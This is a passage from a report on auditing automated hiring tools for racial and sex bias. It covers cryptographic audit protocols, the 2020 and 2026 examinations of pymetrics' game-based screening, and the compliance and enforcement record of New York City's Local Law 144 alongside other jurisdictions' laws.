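2. The company runs its system on the whole pool. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that commits it to those answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor draws a random sample and requests its answers with encrypted queries. The company's server can return each answer without learning which one it was.
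4. The sample includes a few check queries whose true answers the auditor already has, for example from the company's public service.

If $m$ of the $N$ answers in the pool are false, the chance that at least one of $k$ check queries exposes this is

$$1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{N}\right)^k$$

where $q$ is the probability that the company does not recognize a check query. With 5% of answers false and $q = 0.8$, ten check queries give a 34% chance of detection and 50 give 87%. If only 1% are false, 50 check queries give 33%.

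The retrieval itself is quick. The smallest database tested could hold about a million yes-or-no decisions at one bit each, and retrieving one answer took about a millisecond and eight kilobytes of data. With an eight-gigabyte database, it took 3.6 seconds. These times don't include preparing for the audit or running the system on the whole pool.

Godinot and colleagues calculated detection rates for companies trying to hide half of a gap in approval rates. With 50 check queries, concealment raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% for race in data on reoffending, and from 20% to 36% for sex in credit card data. For a small language group in social media posts, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

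The roughly doubled detection rates depend on an assumption about how the company behaves. In all seven settings, the company gives as many false answers as it would need to remove the whole gap from the pool, whereas in the ordinary audit it gives only enough to remove half the gap. Godinot and colleagues reason that a company that cannot see the sample would want a safety margin. A company that accepted a higher risk of failing would give fewer false answers, so concealing the sample would improve detection by less.

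The company also knows who is in the pool, so the model may be fair to those people but not to others. Letting the auditor send fully encrypted applicant data to the model would avoid the need for a shared pool, but would take much more computation.

### Proving which model gave the answer

Cryptography can also show that the deployed model is the one that was audited, without revealing the model. The company first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's parameters but keeps them hidden. It then supplies *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let others verify a statement about the model without learning anything else about it.

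*FairProof* (2024) applies this to individual decisions. Each customer receives a certificate showing how fair the model is for inputs like theirs, and a proof that the committed model produced it. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a method for auditing a service already in use. The method is designed to stop the provider from falsifying its records of customers' queries or using one model with the auditor and another with customers. The auditor learns only an upper limit on the model's size and broad demographic statistics.

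These proofs have required a lot of computation because the simplest approach proves every calculation behind every decision. *FairZK* (2025) avoids this by calculating a limit on unfairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 1,500 times larger, so even if the time grew only in proportion to size, one proof would take almost six days.

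A valid proof also covers only the chosen fairness measure, and it applies to real decisions only if the proofs cover the answers customers receive.

The choice of safeguard depends largely on how much the company will cooperate. An outside researcher can collect a second source or keep a private set of labelled records without asking permission. Concealed queries and cryptographic proofs require the company to change how it answers an audit, so they suit regulators who can demand this change or customers who can make it a condition of purchase.

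## Computing results at the right level: a hiring vendor examined twice

An auditor who has real decisions from a deployed system must still choose which ones to count together. That choice can greatly affect the findings, as it did for the hiring vendor pymetrics. External auditors passed its software in 2020, and its own researchers later published selection rates that met the four-fifths rule. In May 2026, Bommasani and colleagues counted the vendor's decisions separately for each job and found that about a quarter of Black applicants' applications had gone to jobs with adverse impact against Black applicants.

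### Two jobs and one average

Suppose a vendor's software screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Black applicants passed | White applicants passed | Lower rate / higher rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| Second job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 | 2.9 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, the first against Black applicants and the second against White applicants, and both gaps are statistically significant. An auditor who pools the two jobs reports a perfect ratio, even though the Black applicants who failed the first screen may never have applied for the second job.

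Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the software passes 80% of applicants of every race for one job and 20% for the other. If 80 of 100 White applicants choose the first job and 80 of 100 Black applicants choose the second, the pooled pass rates are 68% and 32%, a ratio of 0.47. The whole gap comes from which jobs people applied for.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling a vendor's results across employers applies the federal guidelines incorrectly, or at least incompletely, because they are meant to identify discrimination by a single employer, measured separately for each job.

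### How pymetrics screens applicants

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk tolerance, processing speed and altruism. The model never receives a name, race or sex. pymetrics stores the results for up to 330 days, so someone who applies to a second client in that time gets a score based on the same results.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how pymetrics built a model for each client:

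1. The client chose 50 to 100 employees who did the job well, and they played the games.
2. pymetrics drew a comparison group from its past players to stand in for likely applicants.
3. A data scientist trained a support vector machine to tell the two groups apart.
4. The software tested the model on a third group, usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex. pymetrics built this group to contain equal shares of each race and sex. The software searched for the combination of game features that predicted best with the least bias.
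5. pymetrics deployed the most accurate model that met the four-fifths rule. If no model met it, the client might have to choose different employees for the first step.

Race and sex were not inputs to the model, but pymetrics used them to choose among models. It typically recommended applicants above the 50th percentile and highly recommended those above the 70th. It checked the ratio at both cut-offs, because a model can pass at one and fail at the other.

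### What the 2020 audit examined

Four researchers at Northeastern University audited this process in the summer of 2020. pymetrics gave them its source code and the working files for seven completed client models. Only one model came with its training and test data, and the auditors spent most of their time on that one.

The auditors confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and that the models took no demographic data as input. They then tried to get a biased model past the checks by falsifying the data on the client's employees. Every attempt failed, because the software either corrected the bias or could not produce a model that passed. But nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from uploading an unchecked model. The company relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable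 protection.

The auditors also looked at how pymetrics handled unfinished games. The company replaced each missing value with the median for all players, and some racial groups had more missing values than others. When the auditors filled in the missing values in the test data by other methods, the model still met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, within the limits of the audit's scope. pymetrics paid for the work in full, through a grant to the university, before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors kept the right to publish negative results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. Wilson has made the contract and budget public in *Algorithm Audits*. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the 2021 paper, but the auditors alone wrote the final report on which it is based.

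That pass applied to the test pymetrics ran before deployment, not to the results actual applicants received. pymetrics said it also tested its models on actual applicants each year and replaced any model that failed, but the auditors did not examine this step. They warned that the players in the test group might not resemble the applicants for a particular job.

The difference can change the result. Suppose a model passes 45% of Black players and 50% of White players in the test group, for a ratio of 0.90. If the White people who apply for the job happen to play more like the client's current staff, 60% of them might pass, and the same model would then have a ratio of 0.75. The later data suggest that applicants did differ from the reference group, since the models recommended an average of 58.2% of applicants per position even though the usual cut-off was the 50th percentile.

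pymetrics already had instructions for the more informative test. The auditors' final report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, reproduces a company manual that tells staff to repeat the calculation for "each position/location combination". But the selection rates that pymetrics researchers later published combined all positions and employers.

### Four million applications, counted by position

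Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. In the table, a position fails if a group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. The last column shows results after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Failed, uncorrected | Failed, corrected |
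|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) |

All the pooled ratios are well above 0.8. The last two columns show percentages of the positions tested, not of all 1,746, because the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race.

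The 82 positions that failed for Black applicants received 39,986 applications from them, or 25.87% of all applications from Black people. The 47 that failed for Asian applicants received 115,317 from them, or 14.74% of all applications from Asian people. The failing positions account for a much larger share of applications than of positions because they drew unusually many applications. The 82 positions averaged about 490 applications from Black people, compared with about 200 across all positions tested. This is partly because gaps are easier to detect in positions with more applications.

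The figures of 26% and 15% are shares of applications, although Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) gives them as shares of applicants. The shares of applicants who applied to at least one failing position were higher, at 30.70% of Black applicants and 18.53% of Asian applicants.

If the failing positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Dividing by the number of applications gives an average gap of 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants. The pooled gaps between these groups and White applicants were only 5.8 and 5.0 points.

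The larger gaps seem to have offset each other across jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, calls this "roughly the pattern we found".

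The published counts support this only in part. Only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants after correction, so reversals large enough to fail the rule were rare. Most of the masking probably came from averaging the failing positions with a much larger number that passed. But there must also have been some offset, because the 11,513 missing recommendations equal 7.45% of all Black applications, more than the whole pooled gap of 5.8 points. Black applicants may have had small advantages in other positions, or applied more often to positions that recommended most applicants. The comparison group also varied, since White applicants did not have the highest selection rate in every position.

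Grouping similar jobs did not solve the problem. In management, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.873, although 9 of the 34 positions failed before correction and 5 failed after it. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with a combined ratio below 0.8. Its ratio was 0.646 for Black applicants and 0.790 for Asian applicants, and it had at most ten tested positions for either.

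Differences between men and women were much rarer: 17 positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men. But when the researchers combined race and sex, 43.84% of Black women's applications and 35.43% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against them. These shares are higher partly because each group was now compared with the most successful of a larger number of groups. The 2020 auditors had agreed with pymetrics not to test such combinations.

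### How much the position-level results establish

About 60% of applicants have no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect to undercount adverse impact as a result, because they miss affected applicants and have to leave out many positions. They are probably right about the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, and those that allowed it may differ from the rest.

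The choice between 82 and 136 failing positions depends on the purpose. An auditor who searches 772 positions for failures needs the correction, which should leave no more than about four false alarms among the 82 on average. Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected count may be equally relevant to enforcement, since an agency may investigate selected employers. That makes sense if the agency chose the employer for a reason other than these results, such as a complaint, but not if it chose the employer for having the worst result in the same search.

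The 1,746 positions shared only 555 models, so one faulty model could account for several of the 82 failing positions.

Nobody yet knows why the gaps arose. Bana guesses that some playing styles act as proxies for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having applicants pop balloons, and people who have lived in poverty may approach risk differently. The models also learn from each client's current employees, who may not be a diverse group. She stresses that the study has no causal evidence.

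The researchers also did not examine whether the games predict job performance. An employer with good evidence that they do might be able to justify a gap under Title VII, and the researchers could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well. Many of the positions may fall outside US law, and for those the four-fifths rule is only a convenient measure. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London.

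The data also include only recommendations, so Bommasani and colleagues did not see whom clients hired. They treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, which is plausible when a position receives 2,404 applications on average, but some clients divided the scores into other bands.

### The vendor's response

Harver (2022), another hiring-software company, announced in August 2022 that it had acquired pymetrics. Harver did not respond to a request for comment on the study, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The radio programme Marketplace could not reach pymetrics either. In an earlier white paper, pymetrics (2023) said that it removes bias from every algorithm to comply with EEOC rules, and Bommasani and colleagues do not dispute that it tries to.

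Newer figures are available only in pooled form. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* presents a July 2025 audit for New York City's law, based on applications from 2024. Harver ran the tests, and BABL AI checked them and gave an overall pass. Among the groups large enough to compare, Black applicants had the highest selection rate (59.0%), followed by White (57.1%), Hispanic (54.2%) and Asian applicants (53.9%).

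Black applicants did better in the pooled figures than they had between 2018 and 2022, perhaps because the models or the applicants changed. It is unknown whether individual positions still fail, because the earlier pooled ratios also passed even though 82 positions failed. BABL AI says it did not certify the model as free of bias.

### How the researchers got the data

Bommasani and colleagues wanted to study whether a shared vendor leads many employers to reject the same people. No law gave them access to the data, but pymetrics agreed to supply it. The contract lists their research question first and group-level analyses second.

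pymetrics had 30 days to review each publication and could remove only confidential company information. If the findings were negative, it could start repairs and have the publication describe them. The money came from sources that included the National Science Foundation and a Stanford fellowship, according to Stanford University.

These terms protected the right to publish better than they protected the research itself. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which the university had to stop using the data, so pymetrics could have halted an unfinished study. The contract also bars the researchers from sharing the data, so outsiders can't rerun their published code on the same applications.

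The 2020 auditors saw how pymetrics built its models but had full data for only one of them. Bommasani and colleagues had the results of hundreds of models but could not see how pymetrics had developed them, which is one reason they can't explain the gaps. An auditor with both kinds of access could trace a failing position back to its training data. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, partly because their own findings may discourage other vendors from volunteering it.

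### What to report for positions, employers and vendors

Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact for each position, whether the data cover one employer or many. An audit report could build up from there:

| Level | What to report | What readers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Applicants and selections in each group, applicants of unknown race, impact ratio, significance, cut-off and model version | Whether screening for this job has adverse impact |
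| Employer | Positions tested, failed and too small to test, with the number of applications affected and the shortfall in recommendations | Which jobs the employer needs to investigate |
| Vendor | The same counts across all clients, the positions that share a model, and how often applicants fail everywhere they apply | Whether one model or design choice affects many employers |

The number of positions too small to test matters because large gaps can go undetected in them. Besides using a longer period, an auditor can combine positions that use the same model and cut-off. The auditor should calculate the gap within each position first, then average the gaps. This removes the false gap in the example where the groups applied to different jobs, but opposite gaps can still cancel out, so the report still needs the separate results.

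The last item in the vendor row can't be seen in data from a single employer. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions failed the screen for all four. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, only about 3% would have failed all four. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% failed every time, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

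The shared vendor may not fully explain the repeated rejections, because separate recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues found no excess of repeated rejections in the correspondence study by Kline and colleagues, but that study used résumés designed to be equally appealing. When pymetrics ran 939 of its actual applicants through 495 models, every applicant passed at least 52. However, an applicant would have needed to try about 25 related models to bring the risk of failing every one they tried below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

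Bana suggests that employers regularly let a random group of applicants past the screen, whatever their scores, and see how they perform. Counts of past recommendations can't provide this evidence. If applicants with low scores perform as well as the rest, the screen is rejecting suitable people, and the employer will find it hard to defend any gap the screen causes.

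## What legally required bias audits have produced

The newest selection rates for pymetrics are public because New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to post a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial systems. Two research teams and a state auditor have since examined the results.

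### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The law covers any tool that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or a similar technique to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment.

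The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defines that phrase narrowly. It applies only when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The City of New York's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) gives an example of the last case, in which recruiters choose ten people to interview and software then removes those it rates as a poor fit.

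Under the rule about weight, an employer's choice of weights can determine whether it needs an audit. Suppose a company bases its shortlist 40% on a software score, 35% on a recruiter's rating and 25% on a written test. The company needs an audit because the software score has the most weight. If it changes the weights to 40%, 40% and 20%, the software score no longer outweighs every other criterion, so the law stops applying even though the score still counts for 40% of the result.

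The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the vendor or employer or have a financial interest in either. The department does not approve auditors. A vendor may commission the audit and collect the data for it, but each employer is responsible for making sure an audit has been done.

The audit must give a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. It does not have to cover age or disability. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can differ greatly from the share an employer would interview. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 130 are men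 and 70 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.54.

The department's rules include a worked example for a résumé screener that shows two other limits. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, a ratio of 0.84. The gap is statistically significant (the z-test gives about 2.6), but the rules don't require a significance test and the example doesn't include one. The only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selects seven of the 17 applicants in this group, and selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. An auditor could also leave this ratio out, because the rules allow auditors to exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the group's selection rate and number of applicants.

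Auditors normally have to use *historical data*, meaning records of the tool's actual use. They can combine records from several employers, even if the employers hired for different kinds of jobs, so a published ratio can hide gaps within particular positions, like those in the pymetrics data. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a combined audit only if it contributed its own records. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use *test data*. The department requires an explanation of where test data came from but has set no other standards for them.

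The employer then posts a summary on its website. The summary must include the audit's date, the data source, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and how many people the audit left out because their race or sex was unknown.

Local Law 144 allows an employer to use a tool regardless of its audit results. The department's guidance says that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". In another of its worked examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could post that table and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, but the employer might still be violating city, state or federal laws against discrimination.

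Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### Why so few audits are public

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits the way a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students looked through the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most employers in the sample had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to employers that mainly fill lower-paid jobs.

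| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice about the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

An employer that uses no covered tool has nothing to post, and outsiders can't tell which employers those are, so the missing audits don't show that 95% of employers with New York jobs broke the law. The compliance rate would be 70% if 20 of the 267 employers used a covered tool, but 7% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*, in which a missing audit is evidence of neither compliance nor violation.

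The researchers list several other explanations for a missing audit. The employer might not know about the law, might still be looking for an auditor, might have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't find it, or might be withholding it. When the researchers asked employers, only 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere.

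Some of the 18 audits were duplicates. The 13 different reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. The tools may be mostly fair by this measure, but there is some evidence that employers withhold bad results. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry told interviewers that many tools on the market, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. These accounts can't show how common withholding is.

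The law is meant to help applicants decide where to apply, but the students' experience suggests it rarely does. They often gave up looking for an audit after clicking through an average of 19 pages. None of the reports they found explained the numbers well enough to help an applicant decide.

### What 116 audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the six researchers, including the lead author, work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code. The researchers found 44 reports from 31 organizations, which they counted as 116 separate audits because some reports covered several tools or jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit.

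Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these ratios were for racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not for sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the White group's. The other 59% showed no clear pattern.

The 53% is the share of audits with at least one ratio below 0.8, so it can be much higher than the 2.3% of individual ratios (nine of 386) that Wright and colleagues found below that level in their earlier study. An audit that follows the city's categories can have about 20 ratios that might fall below 0.8. If each had a 2.3% chance of doing so, independently of the others, about 38% of audits would have at least one. The larger sample behind the 53% may also have included more tools with gaps.

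Chance also explains some of the low ratios. If a fair tool selects half of all applicants, it will select a group of 30 people at less than four-fifths of that rate about one time in ten. The 53% is therefore a poor estimate of how many tools are biased, but it does show that many employers will publish an unfavourable ratio when the law requires it.

The data behind the ratios were often a bigger problem than the ratios themselves. Three quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and 9% were unclear about which they used. One set of test data contained invented applicants with scores from a random-number function. With enough applicants, random scores give every group a ratio close to 1.0, whatever the tool does. Another set produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

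When audits used data combined from several employers, readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Some employers' reports also contained many identical results. For example, reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue tools seemed to include results from the same analyses. The rules allow employers to share data, so this is not necessarily a violation, but the reports are not separate evidence about each employer.

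Many audits also omitted or misapplied basic requirements:

- Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool in 86% of audits, although the law requires it.
- They could not identify the job in 62%. The law does not require this information, but without it nobody can check for adverse impact in a particular position.
- At least one impact ratio was above 1 in 54%. This should be impossible, because the law compares each group with the one that has the highest rate. Some auditors had chosen a different comparison group.
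- Of the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13. The other employers may have stopped using the tool.

Employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared unless someone had saved them.

### How much missing demographic data can hide

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered those with complete information. The law requires auditors to leave applicants with missing information out of the ratios and report how many there were.

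Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a tool selected $k$ of the $n$ known members of a group, and $x$ applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in this range:

$$\frac{k}{n + x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{k + x}{n + x}$$

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit also assumes that the tool rejected all of them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected all of them. Dividing each limit by the comparison group's rate gives the range for the impact ratio.

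Suppose a tool selected 90 of 200 applicants known to be Black, another 100 applicants did not state their race, and the comparison rate is 0.50. The published ratio is (90/200) / 0.50 = 0.90. The table also shows a milder assumption, that 40 of the 100 are Black, which matches the 40% share among applicants whose race is known.

| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
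|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the law requires | 90 / 200 = 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All Black, none selected | 90 / 300 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| All Black, all selected | 190 / 300 = 0.63 | 1.27 |
| 40 Black, none selected | 90 / 240 = 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 40 Black, all selected | 130 / 240 = 0.54 | 1.08 |

The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. At 1.27, the adverse impact would be against the comparison group, whose own ratio would be 0.79 (0.50 / 0.63).

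In the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures show how many ratios could be below 0.8 given the missing data, not how many tools violate the four-fifths rule. In the example with 40 unknown Black applicants, the ratio falls below 0.8 only if the tool selected fewer than six of them, a rate under 15%, compared with 45% for the Black applicants who stated their race. Such a large difference would be surprising, though it is possible if people who withhold their race differ in other ways.

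One more published number would narrow the range considerably. Suppose the audit also reported that the tool had selected 45 of the 100 unknown applicants. The lowest possible rate for Black applicants would then be 90 / 255, if all 55 rejected applicants were Black and none of the 45 selected were. The highest would be 135 / 245, in the opposite case. If the comparison rate stays at 0.50, the ratio would lie between 0.71 and 1.10.

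Auditors can't close the gap by guessing applicants' race from their names or addresses, because the department does not allow inferred demographic data. The ban avoids errors from such guesses, but the gap can really be closed only if more applicants state their race and sex, which many prefer not to do.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The law firm DLA Piper summarizes the results in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), as do Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper advises employers on compliance and DCI Consulting sells these bias audits, so both have a commercial reason to emphasize the risk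 to employers.

The department reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it made its decisions.

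One company can have several potential violations, and nobody has fully investigated the 17 counted here, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The sample came from lists, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had published an audit. The lists left out companies that used a covered tool and posted nothing, so the comparison is better evidence about the department's reviews than about how many employers comply.

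The department relied mostly on complaints to find violations. To test this system, the Comptroller's staff called the city's information line with questions about automated hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of the violation. The larger problem, which better call handling would not solve, is that applicants rarely know whether an employer used a tool, let alone how much weight it had.

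In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to improve how it handles complaints and reviews audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

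Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November law-firm briefing, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. It lists Levine's early priorities as including algorithmic decision-making, pricing, subscription cancellation and worker protections. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. However, employers would still have discretion over whether the law applies to them.

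### What other laws require

None of the other main legal routes requires an independent bias audit of hiring software.

| Law or case | Position in late 2026 | Does it require an independent bias audit? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force | Yes, every year |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Due to start January 1, 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for hiring systems | EU bodies agreed in May to delay them | No, the provider assesses its own system |
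| California's civil rights regulations | In force | No, but bias testing can count as evidence |
| US federal law | Government opposes disparate-impact liability | No |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Undecided | No, but the lawsuit can force disclosure of evidence |

Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems every year, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Companies could have done the assessments themselves. The law never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop it in April 2026 and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement later that month.

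In May 2026, Colorado's legislature replaced the Colorado AI Act with SB 26-189, which dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

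Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives rights to individuals instead. An employer must tell applicants when an automated tool materially influences a decision. If the decision goes against an applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The applicant can then ask for the tool's name and version number, correct wrong personal data and, where commercially reasonable, request a review by a person with the authority to change the decision. These rights could help someone rejected because of a factual error, but they do less for someone who suspects discrimination, because the explanation an applicant receives does not include selection rates for other applicants. The version numbers could still help an outside auditor establish which system employers are using.

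The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an official summary, says that only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before enforcement begins. People can still sue for discrimination under existing laws, and the act sets out how courts should divide fault between the company that made the tool and the company that used it.

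Under the European Union's AI Act, software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is high-risk. The provider must manage risks, examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. For hiring systems, the provider checks its own compliance, with no outside assessor. Employers must monitor the system and tell applicants they are using it.

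These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and in May 2026 EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay, according to Goodwin. The duties are broader than New York's because they cover how a company builds its system as well as the results, but applicants will not get a public table of impact ratios.

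California regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. The regulations do not require a bias test, but if an applicant sues, evidence of testing is relevant to both the claim and the defence, including how good and how recent the tests were and what the employer did about the results. An employer that found an impact ratio of 0.6 and ignored it could be in a worse position than under Local Law 144, which requires only that it publish the ratio. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes employers' compliance requirements there as increasingly complex.

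In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and more than a year later the Justice Department declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. These changes make a federal agency less likely to investigate an employer that publishes a low ratio. Applicants can still sue over a low ratio, and they can also sue if they believe the employer adjusted its decisions by race to improve it.

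*Mobley v. Workday* is a federal lawsuit in California against one of the largest suppliers of hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024, the court allowed him to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which could make a vendor directly liable for discrimination. In May 2025, it gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

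An audit under Local Law 144 would contribute little to that claim because it does not have to test for age bias. A lawsuit can also uncover information that the audits omit, because the court can order a company to hand over records of individual decisions, documents and details of the model. But a lawsuit takes years, and much of the evidence may stay confidential.

A lawsuit against another vendor, Eightfold AI, tests whether a company that scores applicants is subject to the federal law on consumer reports, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). That law lets people see and dispute reports about them, so if the applicants win, individual scores could become easier to obtain without any new audit requirement.

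### The case for and against mandatory audits

Supporters of mandatory audits can point out that almost none of this information would exist without Local Law 144. Vendors rarely give outsiders their data voluntarily, and pymetrics was an exception. Researchers compared 116 audits produced under the law and found errors and poor test data that no single report would have revealed. The law also forces employers to ask their vendors for figures they might never have requested.

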